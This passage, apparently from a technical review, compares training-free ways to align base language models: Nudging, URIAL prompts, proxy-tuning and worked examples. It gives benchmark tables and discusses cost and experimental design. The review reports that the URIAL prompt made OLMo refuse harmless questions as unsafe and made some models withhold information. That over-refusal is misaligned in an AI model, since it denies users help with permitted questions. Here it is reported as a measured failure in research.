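The guide adds a whole word at a time, rather than a token, so that the base model can't turn the guide's token into a different word. On GSM8K, the Llama 2 guide usually opened with the token "Sure". The base model then often added "ly", and the resulting "Surely" tended to lead to a worse answer. Splitting the guide's text at spaces gives "Sure," with its comma, which prevents this. It also lets the two models use different tokenizers.

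### Uncertainty as a signal

Nudging relies on the assumptions that a base model is uncertain where an aligned model would write something different, and that a small aligned model can write suitable text there. Fei and colleagues checked both assumptions with Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b, OLMo-7b and their aligned versions, on 200 questions from each of GSM8K, MMLU and just-eval-instruct. They defined shifted positions the same way as Lin and colleagues.

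When Llama-2-70b gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1 on GSM8K, that token differed from its chat version's more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. If 7.8% of positions are shifted, the rate Lin and colleagues found for Llama-2-7b, then slightly more than six of every eleven flagged positions are real shifts and the rest are false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the guide's word is sensible. Missed shifts are more worrying, because the base model is confident at those positions and the guide is not used.

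The second assumption held less consistently. On open instructions, Llama-2-7b-chat had the 70B chat version's token among its top three at 69.7% of shifted positions. Across all models and tasks, the figure ranged from 38.0% for OLMo to 87.6% for Gemma 2, both on GSM8K. These figures overstate how often the guide would write that token, because they count its top three choices and it normally writes its first.

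Like Lin and colleagues' measurement, both of these measurements used text written by the large aligned model, so the 80% may not hold exactly for the mixed text that Nudging produces.

### Results against the large aligned models

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on eleven tasks in mathematics, common sense, symbol manipulation and general knowledge, with up to 1,000 questions each. In the prompt, they asked for reasoning steps but gave no examples. The guides were Llama-2-7b-chat, Gemma-2-2b-it and OLMo-1b-it, which are 7 to 14 times smaller than the base models.

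| Family | Large base alone | Small guide alone | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging beat the guide alone by 9.5 to 15.4 points, so the large base model contributed a good deal. Beating the guide alone is the harder test, and proxy-tuning failed it on most of its programming tasks.

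Nudging's two wins over large aligned models each depend on one task. For Llama 2, it is Coin Flip, where the model must say which way up a coin lies after several people have or haven't turned it over. The large chat model tends to reply that the chance is 50%, and scored 38.3% against 57.4% for Nudging. Without this task, the chat model leads by 58.6 to 57.9. For OLMo, it is MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems on which Nudging scored 71.1% and the aligned model 32.8%. Without it, the aligned model leads by 39.8 to 37.8. It is fair to say that Nudging is about as good as the large aligned model in these two families, but not that it is better.

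With Gemma, half of Nudging's average lead over the guide comes from one task, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. The base model scored 6.7% on it, the guide 4.7% and the combination 86.0%. Most likely the larger base model could do the task but didn't answer in a usable way, while the smaller guide answered properly but got the letters wrong.

The guide wrote about 10% of the tokens on most tasks. For Gemma 2 the share was around 5%, and Fei and colleagues report that this recovered 93% of the large aligned model's performance, compared with 75% for the guide alone. A larger base model helped substantially, but a larger Gemma 2 guide barely helped. Results were fairly stable for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5.

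On the open-ended requests in just-eval-instruct, GPT-4o rated the nudged models about as highly as the large aligned ones and much safer than the base models. Their answers were sometimes awkward, though. Asked whether forced password changes help security, the nudged Llama-2-70b gave reasons and advice and then stopped, while the base model had gone on to invent another question. But the nudged model's answer began by telling the user "you are correct", although the user had only asked a question, and near the end it said "Those this helps!", probably where one model took over from the other.

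### Results against other guide methods

Fei and colleagues compared Nudging with proxy-tuning and with simple averaging of the two models' probabilities. These methods take much longer to run, so the comparison used at most 200 questions per task.

| Method | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Nudging | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |

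For Llama 2, Nudging beat proxy-tuning on nine of the eleven tasks. Its lead for Gemma is less solid, because more than half of it comes from the last-letter task, where proxy-tuning scored 25.3%, and proxy-tuning did better on all three sets of mathematics problems. In these tests, averaging used only each model's five most likely tokens, and proxy-tuning considered only tokens that all three models ranked in their top 100. Commercial services often impose such limits, so the comparison is realistic, but it may understate how well proxy-tuning works with full access. Nudging needs only the probability of the base model's top token. It also beat URIAL's prompt on the eleven tasks, though not on open-ended requests to Llama 2 or Gemma 2.

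### Guides from another family

Fei and colleagues also tried older guides from other developers on Gemma-2-27b.

| Guide for Gemma-2-27b | GSM8K: guide alone / nudged | MMLU: guide alone / nudged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b-it | 14.1% / 43.3% | 49.8% / 64.4% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5% / 65.3% | 40.9% / 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.8% / 74.6% | 57.5% / 66.8% |

With the Llama guide, Gemma beat Llama-2-70b-chat, which scored 48.5% on GSM8K and 57.4% on MMLU. Much of that advantage comes from comparing a 2024 base model with a 2023 one, so comparing the guides is more useful. A guide from another family matched Gemma's own on MMLU but scored about nine points lower on GSM8K, where the OLMo guide scored 31 points lower. The choice of guide therefore matters much more when the answer requires several steps.

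### An instruction about the letter Y

Fei and colleagues describe a request on which Nudging made the answer worse. The user asks for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Llama-2-70b alone began with "You are a young, yummy, yogic" and then got stuck repeating itself, but its adjectives did begin with Y. With the guide, it wrote a polite introduction followed by "You are a helpful assistant." The nudged Gemma model gave the same sentence and nothing else. OLMo's base model was uncertain at every token, so the 1B guide wrote the entire answer, which was also wrong. The large aligned models failed too, though Gemma-2-27b-it got only one word wrong, ending a string of Y words with "wise".

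Fei and colleagues conclude that a guide which can't do a task itself may spoil the base model's partial success. The first line of their prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". After a guide word such as "You", the base model could copy that line with confidence above the threshold, so the guide would never be used again. Confidence is therefore an imperfect signal, because a base model can be highly confident in a continuation that ignores the request.

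### Llama 3

Nudging did worse when Fei and colleagues tried it on Llama 3. It still outscored the 70B base model on most tasks, but the 8B guide alone often scored higher than the two models combined.

| Task | 70B base | 8B guide alone | Nudging | 70B aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 82.8 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.8 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
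| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 |
| Last letters | 34.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 |

On GSM8K, adding a 70B model to the guide lowered the score by almost five points. The apparent win on last letters comes mostly from formatting. The aligned models wrote the letters in capitals, which were scored as wrong, and ignoring case would raise the 70B aligned model's score from 2.7% to 94%.

Fei and colleagues attribute the failure to the extra training in mathematics, coding and reasoning that Meta gave the aligned Llama 3 models, which may have given the small aligned model skills that the large base model lacks. As evidence, they cite Meta's figures for the MATH competition problems, on which the 8B aligned model scored 51.9% without examples in the prompt and the 70B base model scored 41.4% with them.

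That explanation fits hard mathematics, but it doesn't fit GSM8K very well. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the Llama-3-70B base model four worked problems, and it scored 82.2% on GSM8K, nearly nine points above the 8B guide. The set-ups differ, but the base model could evidently solve most of these problems, and Nudging did not bring that ability out. Two possible explanations, which nobody seems to have checked, are that the base model confidently skipped steps the guide would have written, and that the guide's words left it partway through a method it handled badly.

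### A retest on newer models

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested Nudging with guides of 1 to 1.7 billion weights and a threshold of 0.4. These are the scores on 100 GSM8K problems:

| Base model | Alone | Qwen3-1.7B guide | Gemma-3-1b guide | Llama-3.2-1B guide | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 27% | 59% | 58% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 32% | 54% | 66% | 67% | 86% |

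Every guide improved the score, but none came close to the aligned version, whereas the Llama 2 results showed rough parity. The choice of guide could more than double the score. The guides were very small, which probably explains some of the shortfall.

Gan and colleagues found that pairs in which the guide wrote more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse. The Qwen guide wrote 22% to 34%. They suggest that a bad word from the guide leaves the base model less certain, which triggers the guide again. Limiting the guide to 15% of the tokens lowered all four scores they tested, which suggests that frequent interventions are a symptom of a poor match rather than its cause. Someone choosing a guide could therefore run a few dozen questions and reject any guide that writes too much. How often the guide's most likely token appeared among the base model's top 50 did not predict success,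 but with only nine pairs a moderate relationship would be easy to miss.

Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, as AlignBeam does, but only at uncertain positions and with more weight for the more confident model. If the guide's top probability is 0.6 and the base model's is 0.3, the guide's weight is about two thirds, plus a small bonus if the base model also finds the guide's word likely. They report improvements of up to 50%, but that figure comes from a rise from 10% to 15% on 100 safety prompts. On the full test sets, BlendIn scored the same as Nudging on GSM8K and at most two points higher elsewhere, within the margin of error. The safety scores are also hard to interpret, because the same pair of models that scored 10% on the sample scored 90% on the full test.

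*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Nudging as one of 26 ways to combine models that could already follow instructions. With three general models of 7 to 8 billion weights from different developers, Nudging averaged 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.582 for the best single model. With three specialised models of the same architecture, it made almost no difference (0.550 against 0.549). The team, which includes Fei, adapted each method freely and does not present the results as replications. The results suggest that Nudging can combine the strengths of different models, but the experiments didn't test whether it can align a base model.

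### Other ways to choose the moment

Fei and colleagues did not compare uncertainty with other ways of choosing where to intervene. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, did so with a different kind of helper, a value model that scores the base model's candidate tokens. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy depends on the whole distribution. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.45. If a second token also has 0.45 and a third has 0.10, the entropy is about 0.95. If 55 other tokens have 0.01 each, it is about 2.9. Nudging would treat the two cases alike because the top token has the same probability in both.

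On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, intervening at high-entropy positions worked better than choosing positions at random or by the model's attention patterns. Intervening only at the start of the answer was competitive for safety when interventions were few, but it did worse on general requests. For most models, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, far more than Nudging does. These results support using uncertainty to choose where to intervene, though Hu and colleagues warn that some uncertain positions don't matter and some confident tokens have large effects later.

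*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) also uses entropy to decide where to insert a token, but needs no aligned guide. The method calculates which token would most increase a reward model's score, lets the main model continue from it, and keeps the best of several attempts. The paper tests this on models that already had alignment training, so the results are not yet evidence about base models.

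Nudging doesn't check whether the guide is confident. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a tiny guide of 4 million weights that accepts or rejects the base model's tokens, and found that on most tokens its decision was close to a coin toss. The paper's method applies the guide's decision only when the guide is confident and the token is a relatively rare word. This skipped about half of the interventions and improved overall preference scores in most comparisons with applying the guide at every token. The rare-word rule would suit Nudging badly because it favours words like "chemical", while the useful words in Nudging are mostly ones like "So".

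Song and colleagues switch models once per answer, based on the base model's confidence. A 3B aligned model starts the answer, and the large base model writes the rest once the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to six successive draft tokens reaches 0.8. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this raised Llama-3-70B's length-corrected win rate from 2.5% to 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for URIAL. Some of the gain may come from the 3B model's own prose, because the handover came later on these open-ended requests than on mathematics problems, and stricter handover rules, which leave more of the writing to the small model, raised the score further. On GSM8K, where the prompt already contained four worked problems, the draft made no difference to Llama-3-70B and added three points for Gemma-2-27B.

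## Prompts and guide models tested on the same tasks

The evidence for URIAL comes mostly from graded answers to open-ended requests, while the evidence for Nudging comes mostly from questions with answer keys, so comparing them requires running both on the same questions. Fei and colleagues did this with three large base models. They gave each model the URIAL prompt with its three example answers, then ran it with a small guide model and only a one-line instruction. Nudging did much better on the benchmarks, and the two methods scored nearly the same on open-ended requests.

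### Eleven benchmarks

Each cell below gives three percentages for the base model: with a bare instruction, with URIAL, and with Nudging. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In Sports Understanding, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

| Task | Llama-2-70b | Gemma-2-27b | OLMo-7b |
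|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.0 / 47.3 / 46.2 | 6.7 / 70.2 / 74.6 | 18.8 / 17.0 / 24.2 |
| SVAMP | 11.7 / 59.7 / 63.3 | 8.3 / 78.3 / 77.0 | 16.7 / 36.0 / 30.7 |
| MultiArith | 4.4 / 56.7 / 71.1 | 7.0 / 82.8 / 92.2 | 35.0 / 43.3 / 71.1 |
| MMLU | 26.6 / 63.9 / 57.4 | 17.7 / 70.4 / 66.8 | 22.5 / 26.5 / 41.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.3 / 81.2 / 75.9 | 24.2 / 90.1 / 88.9 | 37.1 / 32.8 / 47.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.2 / 52.6 / 59.2 | 16.0 / 63.2 / 69.8 | 71.0 / 3.1 / 68.5 |
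| StrategyQA | 62.7 / 45.0 / 60.0 | 21.3 / 50.2 / 62.3 | 40.6 / 5.4 / 62.9 |
| Date Understanding | 44.7 / 48.2 / 47.7 | 12.5 / 35.2 / 49.9 | 15.2 / 13.0 / 6.0 |
| Sports Understanding | 42.1 / 39.7 / 59.5 | 7.9 / 45.9 / 63.0 | 38.5 / 1.3 / 49.9 |
| Coin Flip | 47.7 / 9.2 / 57.4 | 7.6 / 9.2 / 42.7 | 22.4 / 0.0 / 47.1 |
| Last letters | 1.3 / 8.7 / 38.7 | 6.7 / 62.0 / 86.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Average | 33.8 / 46.6 / 57.9 | 12.4 / 59.8 / 70.3 | 28.9 / 16.2 / 40.8 |

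Nudging scores higher than the prompt by 11.3 points for Llama 2, 10.5 for Gemma 2 and 24.6 for OLMo. The paper's summary table lists 47.6 for Llama 2 with the prompt, but the eleven task scores average 46.6, so the summary figure is probably a typo.

Comparing a guided model only with a base model given the bare instruction exaggerates the guide's effect, because a prompt alone produces much of the gain. Nudging raised Gemma's average by 57.9 points over the bare instruction, and URIAL alone raised it by 47.4, about four fifths as much. For Llama 2, URIAL produced a little over half of Nudging's gain. In both families, the prompted base model scored about four points higher than the small guide alone.

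### Where the prompt loses

URIAL scored higher than Nudging on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge for Llama 2 and Gemma 2. With Llama 2, it also scored higher than Meta's 70B chat model, by 63.9% to 57.4% on MMLU and 81.2% to 77.6% on ARC-Challenge. URIAL and Nudging effectively tied on GSM8K for Llama 2, since a score near 50% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points.

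Coin Flip and the last-letter task account for much of Nudging's lead. Without them, the lead falls from 11.3 to 5.1 points for Llama 2 and from 10.5 to 6.5 points for Gemma 2.

On Coin Flip, where guessing would get about half the questions right, Llama-2-70b scored 47.7% with a bare instruction but only 9.2% with URIAL. Wrong guesses can hardly explain such a low score. More likely, most of the answers gave no definite verdict. Aligned models have the same problem because they tend to answer 50%, and Gemma's aligned version scored only 11.3%. URIAL may therefore have failed here because it made the base model imitate an aligned assistant too closely.

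The problem was milder on the other two yes-or-no tasks. URIAL lowered Llama 2's score from 62.7% to 45.0% on StrategyQA and from 42.1% to 39.7% on Sports Understanding. None of the prompt's three examples answers a question with a plain yes or no. The detective and energy examples discuss a subject at some length, which is a poor pattern for a question that needs a yes-or-no answer.

Without the three yes-or-no tasks and the last-letter task, Nudging's lead over URIAL on the remaining seven tasks shrinks to 1.6 points for Llama 2 and 4.1 for Gemma 2. Dropping tasks after seeing the scores favors URIAL, and a useful assistant must be able to answer yes or no. But the breakdown suggests that URIAL loses mostly because of the form of its answers, which one more example in the prompt might fix.

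The last-letter result for Gemma also helps explain why Nudging scored so far above both of its models on this task. The base model scored 62.0% with URIAL and no guide, so it could evidently do most of the task already and needed help only with answering.

#### OLMo's refusals

URIAL lowered OLMo's average score from 28.9% with no prompt to 16.2%. Fei and colleagues report that the prompt led the model to refuse harmless questions as unsafe, which gave it a score of zero on Coin Flip.

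URIAL's effect on OLMo varied widely by task. It more than doubled the score on SVAMP and raised it on MultiArith, but lowered it on CommonsenseQA from 71.0% to 3.1%. CommonsenseQA and the three yes-or-no tasks account for about four fifths of Nudging's 24.6-point average lead with OLMo. On the other seven tasks, the lead averages 7.4 points.

One of URIAL's three examples is a refusal, and a weak model could easily copy it and refuse too often. But when Hua and colleagues left refusals out, Llama-2-7b's safety score dropped. A prompt with several refusals among a larger number of harmless questions, some of them short and factual, might avoid both problems, but it would need testing on each model.

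Florea (2026), in the bachelor's thesis *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction*, put three examples in the prompt to suit the kind of offensive language each user minded most. On automatic toxicity scores, this brought the answers of Llama 3.1 8B about 51% closer to the ones users had rated highest, and those of Qwen 2.5 7B about 31% closer. Performance on MMLU fell in some set-ups, which is weak additional evidence that safety examples can interfere with knowledge questions. Trache's method, which amplifies the difference between two opposing prompts, achieved at most 12.7% on a similar measure with Llama 3.1 8B. Plain examples may therefore be the stronger tool for this purpose, but the two theses did not share an experiment.

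### Open-ended requests

On just-eval-instruct, prompting scored slightly higher than guide-model decoding in two model families and slightly lower in the third. Each score is the average of ratings from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement.

| Base model | URIAL | Nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 4.39 | 4.24 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 4.45 | 4.41 |
| OLMo-7b | 3.25 | 3.28 |

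Only the Llama 2 difference is large enough to deserve much attention, and the test favours URIAL because its system prompt closely matches the grading criteria, while the instruction for Nudging described the model only as a helpful assistant. Nudged answers also sometimes join the two models' text clumsily, which could lower their clarity scores. The averages exclude safety, so they do not show which method handles harmful requests better.

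Song and colleagues found a much larger difference in the opposite direction when they compared URIAL with openings drafted by their small aligned model, on three base models from 2024. Each cell gives the scores for the bare base model, URIAL and the drafted opening.

| Test | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 2.5 / 7.8 / 20.1 | 2.5 / 9.8 / 23.7 | 3.3 / 9.0 / 23.3 |
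| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 3.5 / 6.5 / 15.9 | 4.7 / 8.4 / 16.2 | 5.4 / 5.9 / 18.4 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.25 / 6.04 / 7.06 | 6.14 / 5.61 / 7.57 | 6.34 / 6.38 / 7.31 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 48.7 / 76.4 / 87.9 | 45.9 / 76.5 / 85.4 | 33.4 / 80.5 / 85.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 47.0 / 85.5 / 98.2 | 47.7 / 81.7 / 98.5 | 38.4 / 89.6 / 98.0 |

The harmlessness scores are win rates against reference answers, judged by a reward model. They are some of the best evidence that a guide can make a base model safer than URIAL does, since the URIAL prompt includes an example of a refusal.

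On TruthfulQA, the guide's advantage is mainly in how many answers are informative. With Llama-3-70B, 99.4% of the drafted version's answers were informative and 88.5% were truthful, compared with 89.5% and 86.4% for the prompted model. With Llama-3.1-70B, the prompted model was slightly more truthful. URIAL seems to have made these models hold back information too often, a much milder form of what happened with OLMo.

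The choice of guide probably explains most of the disagreement with Fei and colleagues. Nudging used small chat models as released, and they wrote about a tenth of the text on most benchmarks. Song and colleagues trained their own guide, Pilot-3B, by giving an aligned Llama model further preference training on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Pilot-3B could draft up to 512 tokens, which was also the limit for the whole answer on MT-Bench, TruthfulQA and HH-RLHF. A win over URIAL in this set-up could therefore come more from the 3B model's writing than from the 70B model's.

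URIAL was also a weak baseline on these newer models, as Zhao and colleagues had already found. It lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score on MT-Bench. Sampling several answers from the unprompted model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest did better than URIAL on MT-Bench for all three base models. This method needs a reward model but no guide model or example answers.

### The prompt beside proxy-tuning

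Fei and colleagues also ran proxy-tuning on the eleven benchmarks, so it can be compared indirectly with the URIAL prompt. The comparison calls for caution because they used at most 200 questions per task for proxy-tuning and up to 1,000 for URIAL.

| Task | Llama-2-70b: URIAL / proxy-tuning | Gemma-2-27b: URIAL / proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.3 / 42.5 | 70.2 / 78.5 |
| MMLU | 63.9 / 53.0 | 70.4 / 65.0 |
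| ARC-Challenge | 81.2 / 69.5 | 90.1 / 79.0 |
| Sports Understanding | 39.7 / 59.0 | 45.9 / 51.5 |
| Coin Flip | 9.2 / 45.0 | 9.2 / 32.0 |
| Last letters | 8.7 / 22.7 | 62.0 / 25.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 46.6 / 53.2 | 59.8 / 61.2 |

A score near 50% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven points, so the 4.8-point difference on GSM8K for Llama 2 could be due to chance. The 10.9-point difference on MMLU is more convincing. Nudging with Llama 2 scored 57.4% on the larger set of MMLU questions and 63.5% on the smaller one, so the smaller set was apparently easier, which should have helped proxy-tuning.

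For Llama 2, proxy-tuning's lead in the overall average comes entirely from the yes-or-no tasks and the last-letters task. On the remaining seven tasks, URIAL averages 58.5% and proxy-tuning 56.8%. For Gemma 2, proxy-tuning still leads on those seven, by 73.3% to 70.0%, mainly because it scores higher on mathematics and CommonsenseQA. Full access to the models' logits might raise proxy-tuning's scores. On present evidence, a general chat prompt and proxy-tuning with a small chat model are about equally good on these benchmarks, except with OLMo, where proxy-tuning averaged 36.3% and the prompt 16.2%.

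### How even the contest was

Fei and colleagues describe the comparison as zero-shot Nudging against a three-shot prompt. None of the prompt's examples resembles a benchmark question, while the guide had been through full alignment training, so these labels overstate how much help the prompt had compared with the guide.

Fei and colleagues also tuned Nudging to the tests but left the prompt fixed. They set the uncertainty threshold to the values that gave the best results, 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other two families. For open-ended requests, they changed it to 0.4 for Gemma 2 and 0.5 for OLMo. This probably made little difference, since scores were fairly stable over that range. The benchmark instruction, which told the model to walk through its reasoning steps, was a more important choice. They say they wanted longer answers because these make better use of the guide's words.

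URIAL could have had similar treatment. The version of its prompt printed by Zhao and colleagues includes a worked sum about hair clips and contains no refusal, so it might well have done better on the arithmetic tasks and on OLMo. In open-ended tests by Hua and colleagues, carefully selected and restyled examples helped the base version of Mistral-7B outperform Mistral-7B-Instruct on all three test sets.

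Testing a fixed prompt still makes sense for a general assistant, because its users may ask about a coin, a tax form or a poem, and nobody can rewrite the prompt for each question. For that use, the 11-point gap is a fair reason for caution about URIAL as it stands. But a developer who wants to process 100,000 mathematics problems knows the task in advance and can put solved problems of the same kind in the prompt. For that developer, the right comparison is between a guide and task-specific examples.

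### Worked examples as the baseline

GSM8K has enough published results to attempt this comparison. The few-shot figures come from Meta's *Llama 2* report for Llama-2-70b, Song and colleagues for Gemma-2-27b, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* for Llama-3.1-8B. The guided results come from that last paper and from experiments by Fei, Liu, Song, Gan and their colleagues. A range covers results from different studies or guides, and a dash marks a missing result.

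| GSM8K accuracy, % | Llama-2-70b | Gemma-2-27b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no guide | 9.6–10.0 | 6.7 | 11 |
| URIAL | 47.3 | 70.2 | – |
| Worked problems in the prompt | 56.8 (eight) | 82.6 (four) | 55.3 (five) |
| Nudging, no examples | 46.2 | 74.6 | 27–59 |
| Proxy-tuning, no examples | 32.0–42.5 | 78.5 | – |
| Worked problems and a guide | – | 85.5 | 76.6 |
| Aligned version | 48.5–51.8 | 85.4 | 87 |

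Llama-2-70b scored higher when prompted with eight worked problems than with any of the general guides, and higher than Meta's chat version. The prompt also did slightly better than the guide that Liu and colleagues trained on GSM8K problems, which brought the 70B model to 53.9%. Only training the 70B model itself on those problems gave a clearly higher score.

The Gemma-2-27b base model scored eight points higher with four worked problems in its prompt than with Nudging, and four points higher than with proxy-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B did about as well with five worked problems as with the best of the small guide models that Gan and colleagues tried, and far better than with the worst.

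These results come from several experiments, so differences of a few points mean little. The experiments used different numbers of examples and different questions. Gan and colleagues used 100 problems, while Fei and colleagues used 200 for proxy-tuning and up to 1,000 for Nudging. Experiments can also differ in how they find the final answer in the text. Worked problems show the model where to put its answer and how to end a solution, so part of their benefit may be that the scoring software can find the answer. A guide provides some of the same benefit when it writes a closing sentence or an end marker.

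The ranking is the same for Llama-2-70b on MMLU. The model scored 68.9% in Meta's test with five examples in the prompt, compared with 63.9% using URIAL, 57.4% using Nudging and 53.0% using proxy-tuning. A small guide model can add little on questions that mostly test stored knowledge, and its words may sometimes lead the larger model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

Liu and colleagues left examples out of the prompts because the Llama 2 chat models handled them badly. A guided base model can still be given examples, because the models only need to share the answer written so far, not the prompt. The base model's prompt can contain eight solved problems followed by the new question, while the guide's prompt contains only the new question in the guide's chat format.

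Examples do not help every model, however. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested five newer base models with and without examples, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K, examples raised a Llama model with three billion weights from 56.7% to 73.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B from 97.7% to 93.0%. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, examples instead lowered the Llama model from 62.1% to 46.4% and raised Qwen3-8B from 52.1% to 72.4%. This scoring does not measure how often the first answer is correct, so the results are not comparable with the others here. But they show that a few-shot baseline can understate a base model's ability if nobody checks whether the examples suit the model.

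### A guide added to a prompted model

A prompt and a guide can also work together, and a developer with a good prompt mainly needs to know what the guide would add to it. If $S$ stands for the score on a test, the contribution of the combination is

$$S_{\text{prompt and guide}} - \max\left(S_{\text{prompt}},\, S_{\text{guide alone}}\right)$$

The subtraction uses the better of the two simpler options, because running both models is unnecessary if one does as well alone.

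Two papers from 2025 report very different results on GSM8K. Song and colleagues describe their small model as weaker than the base models at this task, so its contribution is only the zero to three points that its drafted opening added to the score from prompting with four worked problems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gains were 1.8, 1.2 and 3.1 points, or two to five extra problems solved.

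The effect was far larger in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, where proxy-tuning with the small OLMo 2 guide added 21.3 points to the score from prompting with five worked problems.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Song and colleagues' guide wrote only the opening of each solution, and on GSM8K the large model usually took over early. Proxy-tuning adjusts every token, so it can also affect the middle steps. The OLMo guide was almost as good at these problems as a base model eight times its size, which suggests that it had learned a good deal of arithmetic in training. A guide similar in ability to the base model can make different mistakes and so correct some of the base model's, but a 3B guide can correct less in a 70B model that already solves four out of five problems.

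Neither study combined URIAL with Nudging, and the effect is hard to predict. A good prompt should make the base model more confident, especially at the start of an answer, so Nudging would use the guide less often at the same threshold. That could preserve the prompt's advantage on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but it could also prevent Nudging from using the guide where it is most useful. For example, if URIAL makes the base model give evasive answers to coin-flip questions with high confidence, its probabilities may never fall below the threshold, and the guide would not be used at all.

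### What a fair test would include

No single study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested all the relevant combinations. An experiment that did so would run at least these on the same questions:

- The base model with a general prompt tuned for that model.
- The base model with worked examples, on tasks that are known in advance.
- The guide alone, with its own best prompt.
- The guide with the unprompted base model.
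- The guide with the base model and its best prompt.

The large aligned model, where one exists, would show how much room for improvement is left.

Both methods should get the same amount of tuning, on questions that do not count towards the final score. This covers the choice, number and order of examples in the prompt, and the choice of guide model and threshold, or alpha in proxy-tuning. Chat prompts should include two-turn conversations, because URIAL's single-exchange examples put it at a known disadvantage on follow-up questions.

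Both methods also need equivalent decoding software. Nudging includes rules for breaking loops and uses an aligned model to determine when to stop. A prompted base model should have a repetition penalty and a stop rule that cuts off any further questions it generates. Otherwise, part of the measured difference will come from a few lines of code that either method could use.

Safety scores depend heavily on how responses are graded. Chawla and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases and found that Llama-3.1-8B, with no prompt or guide, refused 16.9% of harmful requests. The benchmarks' own judges rated 49.1% of its responses as safe, mostly because incoherent text is harmless. A method that turns gibberish into fluent refusals would raise the refusal count far more than the judges' safety rating, and a polite redirection without a stock phrase would not count as a refusal. A fair test would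 grade responses to harmful requests for both safety and coherence. It would also count refusals of harmless questions, where OLMo with URIAL did so badly.

The number of questions matters because many of the differences are small. For two methods that each score about 50%, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

if they answer separate sets of $n$ questions. That is 9.8 points for 200 questions and 4.4 for 1,000. Giving both methods the same questions and comparing them one by one usually narrows the margin, but 100 or 200 questions would still be too few to confirm a gain of three points like the one for Gemma-2-27B.

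The experiment should also use recent base models, because results from Llama 2 may not carry over. Gan and colleagues tested Nudging on base models from 2024 and 2025 and found that it sometimes did worse than the base model alone. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-9b scored 58% alone and between 40% and 47% with each of three small guides. Pairs in which a Qwen model guided a larger Qwen base model did badly on all six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues did not test a prompt in place of the guide, so it is unknown whether URIAL or a few worked examples would have avoided the lower scores.

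## What each approach costs to run

In the proxy-tuning paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that a careful prompt can come surprisingly close to instruction tuning, but objected that such prompts tend to be long, which adds computation and leaves less room for the answer. A month earlier, Lin and colleagues had proposed a way to reduce the extra computation. Because URIAL's prompt text is the same for every question, a server can process its 1,011 tokens once and reuse the stored result.

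### The arithmetic for a 70B base model

Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. The model uses these in attention, the step that draws on earlier tokens to process later ones. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so the same opening prompt always produces the same numbers. Prefix caching keeps them in memory, so the model has to process only the question and its own answer, although each new token must still attend to the stored prompt.

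Proxy-tuning can, for example, guide Llama-2-70b with two smaller models, the 7B chat model and its base version. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so the 70B model needs about 140 billion operations per token. The guides add 14 billion each, or 20% in total. At 16 bits per weight, they take up 28 GB of memory on top of the 70B model's 140 GB.

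The cost of attending to the prompt depends on the model's shape. Llama-2-70b has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. For every stored token, attention needs about four operations per number in each layer, two to compare the tokens and two to collect information. For the whole prompt, that comes to

$$4 \times 80 \times 8192 \times 1011 \approx 2.7 \text{ billion}$$

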